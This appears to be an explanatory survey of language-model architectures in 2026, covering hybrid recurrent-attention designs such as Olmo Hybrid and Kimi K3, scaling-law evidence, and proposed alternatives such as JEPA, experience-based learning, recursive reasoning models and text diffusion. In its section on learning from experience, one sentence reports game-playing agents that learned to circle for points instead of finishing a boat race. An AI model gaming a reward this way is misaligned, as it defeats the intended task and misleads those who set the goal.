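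Attention has the opposite weakness. It finds a stated fact easily but has trouble following something that changes many times, such as the ball in the shell game, unless the model writes out the steps. A recurrent layer can update its state at each swap, but only if its update rule allows a swap. The ordinary Gated DeltaNet rule does not. If the state holds two numbers and the key is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the strongest possible update averages the two numbers, which destroys the information about which was which. Olmo Hybrid doubles the subtracted term, and the update can then exchange them:

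$$I-k k^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}\qquad I-2k k^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

In mathematical terms, this means giving the matrix a negative eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales vectors in a particular direction. A swap multiplies the difference between the two numbers by −1, so its matrix has an eigenvalue of −1.

Merrill and colleagues trained small models on short pieces of code to test both abilities. In the first task, a program swaps the values of five variables and the model must give the final value of one. The recurrent model and the hybrid stayed nearly perfect at every length tested, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of swaps rose. In the second task, the model must look up one entry in a list of zeros and ones. The transformer was nearly perfect and the hybrid was perfect, but with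 128 entries the recurrent model was right only 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The third task combined them. The program swaps variables that each point to a place in the list, and the model must then give the item at one of those places. Only the hybrid solved it reliably. The team also proved that a hybrid can solve this task at any length, using recurrent layers to track the pointers and attention to read the list. A purely recurrent model cannot, and if a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, neither can a transformer with a fixed number of layers.

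The best-known hybrids may not have this advantage. Merrill and colleagues report that Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear (the smaller predecessor of Kimi K3) leave out the doubled term. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) confirms with a derivation that the eigenvalues in Kimi Delta Attention all lie between 0 and 1. When Merrill and colleagues removed the doubling from their own small hybrid, its accuracy fell to 36% after 128 swaps (guessing gives 20%) and to 57% on the combined task (guessing gives 50%).

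### How Olmo Hybrid was built and tested

The team tested the design at small scale before training the full model, and later repeated those tests more carefully with models from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. The error here is the number of bits a model needs per byte of text in a set of mathematics, programming and question-answering tasks, so lower is better.

| Design | Full-attention layers | Error at 60 million | Error at 1 billion |
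|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 1.155 | 0.682 |
| Gated DeltaNet with attention, 1:1 | 50% | 1.093 | 0.674 |
| Gated DeltaNet with attention, 3:1 | 25% | 1.077 | 0.669 |
| Gated DeltaNet with attention, 7:1 | 12.5% | 1.082 | 0.675 |
| Gated DeltaNet alone | 0% | 1.080 | 0.677 |
| Mamba-2 with attention, 3:1 | 25% | 1.130 | 0.698 |
| Mamba-2 alone | 0% | 1.146 | 0.718 |

The kind of recurrent layer mattered more than the exact share of attention. At 1 billion parameters, every mix with Gated DeltaNet beat the transformer, and the mix with Mamba-2 lost to it. Spreading the attention layers evenly through the network worked slightly better than putting them in the middle. These comparisons are slightly inexact because designs with the same nominal size differ somewhat in parameter count.

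The full model was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. The comparison behind its savings of 49% on MMLU and 35% on web text is imperfect, because the hybrid differed from Olmo 3 in several small ways. It had two fewer heads, followed a smoother schedule for reducing the size of its training steps, and was trained on the improved mixture of text that the institute had assembled for its larger, 32-billion-parameter transformer. The better text could account for part of the saving. The team reports that early trials with the old mixture showed similar trends, but only near the start of training.

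A scaling law gives a check that doesn't depend on the recipe, since the team trained the smaller models on identical text with the same settings. It fitted each design's results to the formula

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $L$ is the error, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited resources, and these exponents have nothing to do with the $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ of Gated DeltaNet. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the hybrid's $B$ was 83.7 and the transformer's 94.9, and the ranges of uncertainty did not overlap. If $E$ and $A$ were equal, the transformer would need $(94.9/83.7)^{1/0.22}$, or about 1.8, times as many tokens to reach the same error.

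The team's own projection, which lets all five quantities vary, puts the token saving at 1.3 times for 1 billion parameters, 1.68 times for 7 billion and 1.89 times for 70 billion. The 7-billion figure means 40% fewer tokens, which is between the two savings measured on the full model, so the new text mixture probably doesn't explain most of those measured savings.

The figure for 70 billion parameters is much weaker evidence, because the fit uses no model above about 1 billion. It predicted the 7-billion hybrid's error very closely (2.14), but it predicted 2.05 for the 32-billion transformer, whose actual error was 2.02. That 0.03 difference is about as large as the hybrid's projected advantage. With a training budget of 10²² operations, for instance, the hybrid is projected to lead by 0.042, but the uncertainty range runs from a lead of 0.14 to a deficit of 0.06. These fits don't show whether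 the saving keeps growing in models of the size that leading labs train.

The hybrid also has clear weaknesses. After the first stage of training it trailed Olmo 3 on programming (17.1 against 19.6) and general question answering (66.8 against 68.5), and it caught up only in the second stage. The gap was wider after the team had turned both models into assistants. The final hybrid scored 10.1 against Olmo 3's 23.5 on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, and 57.3 against 69.3 on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. It kept its lead on MMLU (73.6 against 69.1), and an automatic judge preferred its answers more often. The team had reused the data it prepared for Olmo 3 and thinks data adapted to the hybrid would help.

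That explanation is plausible, but MiniMax also found that its hybrid was weaker at multi-step reasoning, even though it had looked fine on ordinary benchmarks. Two developers using different recurrent layers have now reported the same kind of problem.

They also had the same trouble with rounding. Small numerical differences build up in a state that the network updates thousands of times, and Olmo Hybrid's scores were sharply lower until the team switched off two common software speed-ups. With those off, the hybrid wrote 1,066 tokens a second at a length of 32,000, compared with 1,247 for Olmo 3. Storing the state at four bytes per number instead of two recovered similar scores with one of the speed-ups back on. This takes only about 1 MiB more memory per layer, so better software could probably remove most of the slowdown.

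### Why would a hybrid learn faster?

Merrill and colleagues offer a theory of why a model that is good at following swaps would need less text to pass an exam in law or biology. They assume that predicting text consists of a huge number of small tasks, some common and some rare, which a model learns one by one. If the architecture can express a task, a small part of the network can learn it from few examples. Otherwise the model has to memorise something like a table of common cases, which takes more examples. A design that can express more tasks would therefore have lower error after training on the same amount of text.

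The team's own experiments are evidence against this explanation. Models without the doubled term follow swaps much less well, but at 1 billion parameters such a hybrid had an error of 0.667, slightly lower than the chosen design's 0.669. If the ability to follow swaps reduced the amount of training text needed, weakening it should have raised the error. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that Gated DeltaNet may have some other benefit. Smoother training is one candidate, since Olmo Hybrid had fewer sudden jumps in the size of its updates than Olmo 3.

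Qiao and colleagues found that their hybrids, including one with Gated DeltaNet, had almost the same error on short texts as a full transformer, so they did not find the saving that Merrill and colleagues report. Qiao's models were smaller, used one recurrent layer for each attention layer, and were trained on more text relative to their size. Olmo Hybrid still finished ahead after training on more than 800 tokens per parameter, as many as most of Qiao's models, which is some evidence against the idea that a hybrid's lead disappears with longer training. The disagreement remains unexplained, and a third group would have to repeat both set-ups to resolve it.

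### Do the added recurrent layers do much?

Two papers from 2026 seem to show that recurrent layers contribute little. In *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) study chains of lookups in which each answer determines where to look next. They prove that $L+1$ full-attention layers are enough for a chain of $L$ lookups, but that a hybrid with $L-1$ full-attention layers fails even if $2^{3L^2}$ linear layers follow each of them. For two lookups, three full-attention layers are enough, but one followed by 4,096 linear layers is not.

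The proof covers every linear layer that works as a recurrence, including Mamba and Gated DeltaNet. It holds, however, only when

$$Hdp\le n^{2^{-4L-2}}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ the numbers per head, $p$ the bits per number and $n$ the length of the text. With 32 heads of 128 numbers at 16 bits each, the left side is 65,536. For two lookups the exponent is 1/1,024, so the text would need at least $65{,}536^{1{,}024}$ tokens, a number with more than 4,900 digits. The theorem therefore rules out nothing that an actual model might do with an actual document.

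Ye and colleagues acknowledge that what their result means for real models still needs to be verified in practice. They also write that linear layers bring no substantial gain in performance, but this goes further than their theorem, which shows that linear layers can't stand in for missing attention layers on one kind of task. That theorem is compatible with Merrill and colleagues', which shows that linear layers add something on another kind of task.

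In the second paper, Qiao and colleagues found that limiting the recurrent layers to recent text hardly affected errors on long documents. They also tested small hybrids whose replacement layers could access only the latest 128 tokens. With enough training, these did about as well as hybrids with recurrent layers. Larger windows slowed progress. A window of 2,048 tokens already contains most of what helps to predict the next word, so the full-attention layers gained less from learning to search further back. On this view, the replacement layers matter mainly because they affect what the full-attention layers learn.

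In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave released hybrids a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango = wood", and asked for one of the values. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the answer first appeared at a particular attention layer, which agrees with Qiao and colleagues, but the three recurrent layers just before it also affected which question the model answered. Zeng and colleagues ran two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied the last-token output of those three layers from the first prompt into the second. In 99% of trials, the model then answered the first prompt's question. Copying from any other group of recurrent layers had no effect.

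In these models, attention performs the lookup, but recurrent layers prepare the query that determines what it looks up. This was true of two model families. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the relevant recurrent layers in IBM's Granite 4.0 with those from Qwen3.5, retrieval accuracy recovered to between 92% and 94%, even though Granite uses Mamba-2 and Qwen uses Gated DeltaNet.

The study shows that the recurrent layers in a hybrid do more than save memory. It doesn't show that recurrence is necessary for preparing a query, because an ordinary transformer prepares its queries without it, and a trained network can depend on a part that another network would never have needed. The result is consistent with the finding that recurrent layers carry little information from far back, because the question was at the end of a short prompt.

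### Which current models are hybrids

By late 2026 several developers had released hybrids that differ considerably in how much attention they keep. *SpectralShift* (2026) lists Nemotron-H, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear among recent models that use linear attention.

| Model | Developer | Recurrent layer | Layers with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | Gated DeltaNet | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Kimi Delta Attention | 25% |
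| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia | Mamba-2 | 15% |
| Granite 4.0-H | IBM | Mamba-2 | 10% |
| Nemotron-H | Nvidia | Mamba-2 | 8% |

Kimi K3 is the most important entry because of its size. Kimi (2026) describes it as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters and says it is built on Kimi Delta Attention. *Kimi K3*, a summary of the technical report by the newsletter arxiviq, reports that the model activates 104 billion parameters for each token and accepts texts of up to a million tokens. Its remaining attention layers compare all tokens but store the keys and values in compressed form. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, treats it as a frontier-level model. He also reports that on 4 November 2026 Moonshot released the parameters of a successor, K3.1 Pro, which changes the attention further.

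K3 shows that a hybrid can work at a scale where MiniMax had feared hidden defects, but the size of the benefit is much less clear. Moonshot claims that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that the company credits this gain to Kimi Delta Attention together with new connections between layers, a sparser use of parameters, and better data and training methods. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain comes from the recurrent layers.

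DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a "hybrid attention architecture" that combines two forms of attention. One merges the stored keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into a single entry and limits how many entries each query can use. The other compresses the store more heavily. DeepSeek says this makes texts of a million tokens practical. The store still grows with the text, though more slowly, so the design is a variant of the transformer and not a hybrid in the sense used here. It is also a reason to doubt that long texts will force everyone to adopt recurrent layers.

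The developers of the leading closed models do not publish enough to place those models in the table, but the open models that some of them have released give a hint. Qiao and colleagues count OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 3 among the models that combine full attention with layers that need less compute and memory. In both models, those layers are sliding windows, not recurrent ones. Either company could have made a different choice for its flagship, where the cost of serving millions of users gives it more reason to save memory. Any claim about whether GPT or Gemini models contain recurrent layers is therefore a guess.

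### Replacement or extension

Hybrids did well on the equal-compute test at 7 billion parameters, and the projection that they would also do well at larger sizes is plausible. Kimi K3 has 400 times as many parameters as Olmo Hybrid, but there is no matching transformer to compare it with. The evidence suggests that one well-designed hybrid needs roughly a third to a half less training text than a transformer, though its reasoning after the final stages of training remains an open question.

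Only some developers have adopted mixed designs. Two of the main Chinese developers each have a flagship series in which three-quarters of the layers are recurrent, while DeepSeek and MiniMax have chosen forms of attention that need less computation. The closed labs' architectures are unknown. There has been no shift among the open models of 2026 as one-sided as the one in 2017 and 2018, when transformers quickly replaced recurrent translation systems.

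Hybrids are far from making the transformer obsolete, and may be inherently unable to, because every successful one needs full-attention layers. Qwen3.5, for example, still depends on attention to find "wood" in a list of eight pairs. Such a model is more accurately described as an extended transformer in which attention has a specialized role than as a successor.

A network with no attention would be a real replacement for the transformer, and the trials for Olmo Hybrid give that idea some support. In the table above, Gated DeltaNet alone had a lower error than the transformer at 1 billion parameters. According to the scaling fits, however, it needs about 20% more tokens than a transformer at that size, but would need about 1.7 times fewer at 70 billion. That projection is based on average error in predicting text, and a model can have a low average error yet fail to find one sentence in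 a long document. Developers of a network without attention would first have to solve this recall problem, either with a much larger state or with some way of storing exact details outside it.

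## The view that a different way of learning is needed

Hybrids such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 change the network but still learn mainly by predicting the next token. Some researchers think this training method is the real obstacle. Yann LeCun argued, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, that scaling up language models would never be enough to reach human-level AI, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer.

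Few of these researchers want to abandon neural networks. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the brain is a neural network, so even a very different kind of AI would probably be one too. He says LeCun expects the first human-level systems to use deep learning without being language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects them to combine deep learning with something else.

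### What token prediction may leave out

The critics mainly complain that language models stop learning after training, need too many examples, and plan badly because they lack a sound model of the world.

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can use whatever is in its current text, and software can save notes for later, but more lasting learning requires new training. Developers then have to mix old material in with the new, because a network trained only on new material tends to lose what it learned before. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

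Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, thinks that notes can't replace learning. In the discussion of his essay *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines a model trained on text with all traces of linear algebra removed. The model then gets several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and has to go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, because a sentence about eigenvectors makes no sense to a reader who doesn't understand matrices, and each run of the network has only a fixed number of layers to work everything out. The next run starts with the same parameters, so the textbook is no easier to understand, whereas a student's brain changes as she reads.

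A critic in the same discussion replied that the model could write explanations for itself. These would become part of the text, and their stored keys and values could then serve the same function as updated parameters. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, so the model's own would only make the textbooks longer. The critic thought training could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, though perhaps very inefficiently.

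Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem about chains of thought supports the critic's argument in principle, because the computations it covers include learning algorithms. Byrnes accepts this but considers it unrealistic, and the theorem doesn't show that training would find such a solution. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. Byrnes also warns readers not to conclude from the essay that language models cannot reach superintelligence, although he believes they cannot, for other reasons.

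Researchers are also trying to make the parameters less fixed. In February 2026 the company Sakana presented Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small change to the language model's parameters. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. It shows that a model can absorb a document without a slow round of training, but not that it can learn the way a student of linear algebra must, building each idea on the last for months.

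People also seem to need far less material to learn from than AI systems do. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a 12-year-old has heard perhaps a hundred million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens, at least 100,000 times as many. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, learned from about 18 years of human games and then from 13,300 years of play against itself.

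The essay argues that most such comparisons are unfair, because people bring a lot of knowledge to a new task. Its best evidence is a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who altered a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and enemies. People finished the original in under two minutes, but when the main visual cues were hidden, they took more than twenty and explored almost at random. Hiding most of these cues hardly affected a learning program tested on a smaller version of the game, because the program had never relied on them.

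Byrnes agrees that a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours also has years of earlier experience. But he points out that no known general algorithm could spend 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm, EfficientZero V2, could learn from about two years of varied driving to drive as well as a person. That version would need over a thousand times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla. So prior knowledge explains much of the gap between people and machines on any single task, but researchers still don't know how to give a machine that knowledge as efficiently as a child acquires it.

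The complaint about planning concerns world models, which predict how a situation will change, especially after an action, so that a system can test a plan before carrying it out. *Transformer* describes two experiments on whether predicting tokens produces such a model. In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. In a later study, transformers predicted driving directions in New York almost perfectly, yet their internal map of the city included many impossible routes. Token prediction can evidently produce a world model, but good predictions don't guarantee that the model is accurate.

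### Predicting representations

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A system that predicts raw video has to predict every pixel, down to the movement of each leaf on a tree, which is impossible and useless. A JEPA instead predicts a summary of what comes next, which can omit such details.

During training, a network called an encoder, $E$, turns the visible part of a video, $x$, into a vector. A predictor, $P$, uses this vector to guess the vector for the hidden part, $y$. Training reduces the distance between the guess and the actual vector:

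$$\text{error}=\lVert P(E(x))-\bar{E}(y)\rVert$$

The bar marks a second copy of the encoder. Without some safeguard, the encoder could reach zero error by giving every video the same vector, and it would learn nothing. The usual remedy is to update the second copy slowly to follow the first, and to send no training signal through it directly.

In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta used this method to control a robot arm. They first trained a model on ordinary video, then trained a predictor that also received the arm's movements. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal as a vector, tries many movements in the predictor, and chooses those that should end closest to the goal. Suppose the goal's vector is (1, 0), and the predictor gives (0.2, 0.9) for a move left and (0.9, 0.1) for a move right. Those points are 1.20 and 0.14 from the goal, so the arm moves right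 and the system plans again. Transformer reports that the robot could move specific objects it had never seen before.

This is close to pure planning with a world model, but the tasks were short and simple. LeCun hopes that similar systems will eventually plan abstract projects, such as entering a new market, but nobody has demonstrated that yet. The encoder in V-JEPA 2 is a transformer that processes patches of video instead of words, so LeCun's proposal replaces the training objective and can leave the architecture almost unchanged.

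Other companies use the name "world model" for systems that generate video. Google's Genie 3 turns a description into a scene that a user or a program can explore for a few minutes, but it predicts pixels, which LeCun wants to avoid. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that current general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", referring to a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Making them much better would take a lot of first-person video of everyday tasks, which is scarcer than text.

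### Learning from experience

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Richard Sutton and David Silver argue that machines should learn mainly from the results of their own actions, because imitating people limits a system to roughly what people already know. They imagine agents that act over months or years and learn from measurable consequences in the world, such as a student's exam results, instead of from a person's opinion of each answer.

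Their example of success is AlphaZero, which Silver's team at DeepMind built in 2017. It started with the rules of chess and no human games. In each position, it searched through possible continuations, using its neural network to estimate which moves were promising and which side was likely to win. It then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the eventual winner. As the network's estimates improved, so did the searches, and AlphaZero eventually beat Stockfish, a leading chess program.

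Outside games, the feedback is often too thin for this to work well. If a system attempts a long task and learns only whether it passed or failed, the result gives it at most

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information, where $p$ is its chance of passing. That is 1 bit when the chance is one half and only 0.08 bits when it is 1%. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses this kind of reasoning to estimate that training on the longest tasks may yield less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. In next-token prediction, by contrast, every token in the text provides a correction.

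Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s, gets more out of each attempt by learning before the outcome is known. The system keeps an estimate, $V(s)$, of how good each situation $s$ is. When it moves to a new situation, $s'$, it adjusts the old estimate towards the new one:

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\,[\,r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\,]$$

Here $r$ is any reward received on the way, $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment, and $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=1$. If a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, and a move later at 80%, it raises the first estimate to 53% without waiting for the game to end. The brain's dopamine system appears to work in much the same way.

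Language-model developers have already adopted part of this programme. After a model has learned to predict text, they have it attempt programming and mathematics problems, check its answers automatically, and reinforce what worked. According to Transformer, this accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding. Silver wants to leave out human text altogether.

The evidence for that step comes mostly from games, where the rules are exact and the winner is obvious. Rewards for real-world tasks are hard to specify. In an early OpenAI experiment, programs controlling boats in a racing game learned to circle for points instead of finishing the race. A system that learned only from experience would also start without the knowledge and fairly good sense that training on human text provides.

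### Small networks that run many times

Other researchers accept that hard problems need many steps of computation but object to having the model write those steps down. Each time the model writes a token, it reduces its state to a single choice from its vocabulary. With the 37,000 tokens used in the 2017 transformer, that choice carries at most about 15 bits, whereas a vector of 512 numbers at 16 bits each holds 8,192 bits. A model that feeds its vectors back into itself could therefore keep much more of its intermediate results.

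The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, published by Wang and colleagues in 2025, does this with only 27 million parameters. One part of the network updates its vectors many times for each update of a slower part, and an outer loop then feeds the result back in so that the network can correct its answer. Both parts consist of transformer layers. Later that year, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model reduced the design to a single network with two layers and 7 million parameters:

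$$z\leftarrow f(x,y,z)\ \text{ several times, then }\ y\leftarrow f(y,z)$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ the current answer and $z$ a working vector. The network $f$ improves its working vector, uses it to revise the answer, and starts again.

Both models became known for their scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a transformation, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, a grey column separates two panels, and the answer marks the cells that are filled in both. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored about 40%, which was unusually high for its size.

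The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, then tested the model on puzzles it had kept hidden and reported a score of 32% in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). It also examined which parts of the model produced the score. When an ordinary transformer of similar size replaced the two-speed network, the score stayed within about five percentage points of the original, so the design that gave the model its name contributed little. The outer loop contributed much more, especially during training.

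Most of the performance also came from training on the example grids of the test puzzles. The model did not see the answers, but it adjusted its parameters to each puzzle and gave each one its own label. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Tiny Recursive Model learns in the same way, and that neither model can pick up a new rule just by looking at the examples, so a new puzzle requires more training.

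The Tiny Recursive Model reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Its results support the foundation's finding that repeated correction matters more than the two-speed design, and they are good evidence that a small network can solve some puzzles by running many times. It is unclear whether looping would also help a system that has to know about medicine or law, because it adds computation but no room to store facts.

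### Dragon Hatchling

The company Pathway designed Dragon Hatchling to avoid the need for retraining. Its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Lorica (2026) in *What Comes After Transformers?* that transformers are badly suited to handling time and learning from experience, and that chain of thought glues reasoning onto them. Dragon Hatchling replaces ordinary attention with a form of linear attention, so it belongs to the recurrent family used in today's hybrid models. Its activations are never negative, and its state stores associations between many artificial neurons.

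Engdahl and colleagues adapted it to ARC puzzles in a version called BDH-CQ, which works in two stages. It first reads the examples one at a time and updates a memory, $S$. It then works on the new grid by repeatedly changing a set of vectors, $H$, while the memory stays the same:

$$S_t=U(S_{t-1},D_t)\qquad H_{r+1}=F(H_r,S_K)$$

$D_t$ is an example, $K$ is the number of examples, and $U$ and $F$ are networks with fixed parameters. The model therefore learns each rule from the examples alone. With 150 million parameters and two attempts per puzzle, it solved 29.5% of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

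It did so for about $0.0007 per puzzle. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, scored 34.2% at its low setting for $0.04 per puzzle, or 57 times as much, though a later price cut reduced the ratio to 11. Even the lower ratio overstates Pathway's advantage, because its figure covers only chip rental, while OpenAI's is a retail price. Luna is also a general-purpose model, whereas BDH-CQ was built for grid puzzles and trained only on them. The largest language models are far more accurate. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, though on a different set of puzzles.

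On a series of new puzzles, BDH-CQ extended lines to the edge of the grid correctly in all 48 tests, including at distances well beyond those in its examples. It did worse at sorting bars by height. The examples had at most four bars, and the model was nearly perfect with five, but it got 29 of 36 answers right with six, 8 of 24 with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. In a repeat of the eight-bar test, adding an eight-bar example raised its score from 0 to 13 out of 24. So the model can apply some rules far beyond what it has seen, but for others it needs an example about as hard as the test.

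Outsiders can't yet learn much about why it works, because Pathway keeps the exact update rules and training recipe secret. The people who audited the score, from New York University and the Polish group Bielik, are co-authors of the paper. Pathway also reports that Dragon Hatchling solved over 97% of about 250,000 very hard sudoku puzzles, while several leading language models failed completely. Stamirowska concedes in MIT Technology Review's *These startups are chasing the next big thing in LLMs* that an ordinary language model could write a program to solve them.

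### Text diffusion

Text diffusion is a smaller change, since the model still learns from existing text and its network can remain a transformer, and LLaDA's network is nearly one. MIT Technology Review reports that Inception, which sells diffusion models, claims its Mercury 2 matches some of OpenAI's GPT-4 models at ten times the speed. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the comparison is with a much older generation. Google has a prototype called Diffusion Gemma.

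Filling in several words at once is faster, but the words may not fit together. Suppose the model has to fill two blanks in "She moved to ___ ___", and New York and Los Angeles are equally likely. If it fills both at once, it chooses each word separately, and half the time it will write "New Angeles" or "Los York". It can avoid this by filling one blank first, but then it needs another pass. The more closely words depend on each other, the fewer the model can fill in at once without such errors.

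Diffusion lets a model work on the end of a passage before the beginning, which could help it plan the text. It doesn't address fixed parameters or the amount of training data needed. Of these proposals, it is the easiest for an existing lab to adopt and the least relevant to whether machines need to learn differently.

### How far the tests have gone

| Proposal | Transformer layers inside? | Largest published test |
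|---|---|---|
| JEPA | Yes, in V-JEPA 2 | about 1 billion parameters and over a million hours of video |
| Experience without human data | Not in AlphaZero, but possible | about 40 million games of self-play |
| Recursive reasoning models | Yes | 27 million parameters |
| Dragon Hatchling | No | about 1 billion parameters |
| Text diffusion | Yes | 100 billion parameters |

The figure for Dragon Hatchling comes from Pathway's first paper on it, *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025). In that paper, models of up to a billion parameters performed about as well on language as the GPT-2 design. The largest diffusion model in the table is Ant Group's LLaDA2.0, and its developers converted it from an ordinary language model instead of training it from scratch. Kimi K3 is 28 times as large as LLaDA2.0 and about 2,800 times as large as V-JEPA 2.

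These numbers are not directly comparable, because a model learns different things from a chess game, an hour of video and a page of text. They do show that the most ambitious proposals have never been fairly tested against a leading language model. Their supporters can reasonably blame a lack of resources. But the rival designs that Tay and colleagues tested also looked competitive when small, and some fell behind as they grew.

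### The cortex as an existence proof

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that the human brain already proves that a much better learning algorithm exists, whether or not any of these proposals succeeds. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes regards it as a single learning algorithm that starts from random connections and learns to handle vision, language and science. The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome, so he thinks they must be fairly simple. Evolution can't have prepared the cortex for rocket engineering, because our ancestors on the savannah didn't need it.

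Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has led to a program that can do what the cortex does. Byrnes concludes that the algorithm hasn't been discovered yet. He guesses that it could train a human-level system on about one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that the language models of 2022 needed, which would let a small group gain a sudden lead. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so his figure is around 2 × 10²². He doesn't defend this estimate in the essay.

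The brain shows that a physical system can learn continually and start companies without reading trillions of words. It is weaker evidence that its way of learning is simple. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, while a program that defines and trains a basic transformer takes perhaps 50 kilobytes. Most of the genome has nothing to do with learning, but it would still have room for a learning algorithm thousands of times longer than the transformer's.

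A critic commenting on *Foom & Doom 1* thinks the brain looks far more complex than a language model, and adds that even a simple core can take years to develop. The essentials of modern language models could fit in 30 pages, yet getting them to work took a long series of improvements. Byrnes compares the missing algorithm to an elegant proof that mathematicians have failed to find for a century. That comparison explains why a simple idea could remain undiscovered, but gives no reason to expect its discovery soon.

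Others doubt that deep learning is missing anything. They think the cortex does roughly the same thing, with far more connections. *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* suggests that brains, unlike artificial networks, are enormously oversized for their data and make very large adjustments as they learn. Such a network would memorise little and perform badly for a long time before finding a solution that generalised well. If this is right, researchers could get closer to the brain by changing the size and training of existing networks.

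Byrnes accepts that this story is coherent but doesn't believe it. In the discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, he replies that the brain keeps learning, plans with a world model and has circuits that look nothing like transformer layers. He adds that people born deaf and blind are about as capable as others, even though they miss almost all the sensory data that supposedly makes up for how few words children encounter.

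The two sides disagree about whether a better algorithm would reduce the need for computing power. If Byrnes is right, it will make large data centres unnecessary. If the brain's advantage comes from its size, as the essay on sample efficiency suggests, a machine that learned from as few examples as a person would need more computing power than today's models, and a group without that much computing power would gain little from a clever idea.

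### What the results of 2026 rule out

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests several of the claimed limits together. It consists of small games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls and the goal by acting, and they score higher if they use fewer moves. People can solve all the games, but the best of the leading models scored 0.5% at the time of release. According to the foundation's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context.

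These results make it hard to maintain that language models cannot explore and plan in an unfamiliar world, at least a small digital one. The difference between the two scores is also relevant to Byrnes's argument. Better handling of the model's record of the game raised the score by 37 percentage points, which suggests that notes can make up for fixed parameters over the length of a game. However, a game is much shorter than a course in linear algebra, and Astra may have practised on many similar games in training.

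Results on FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, are evidence against the claim that token predictors can only repeat what they have read. When Epoch released Tier 4, the hardest group, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the test saturated.

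Astra's architecture is not public, so neither result shows what a transformer in particular can do. The results also do not show that token prediction alone is enough, because leading models also learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and FrontierMath problems have such answers. Sutton and Silver could fairly claim that the part of their programme labs have adopted is working, while learning without human text remains untested at this scale.

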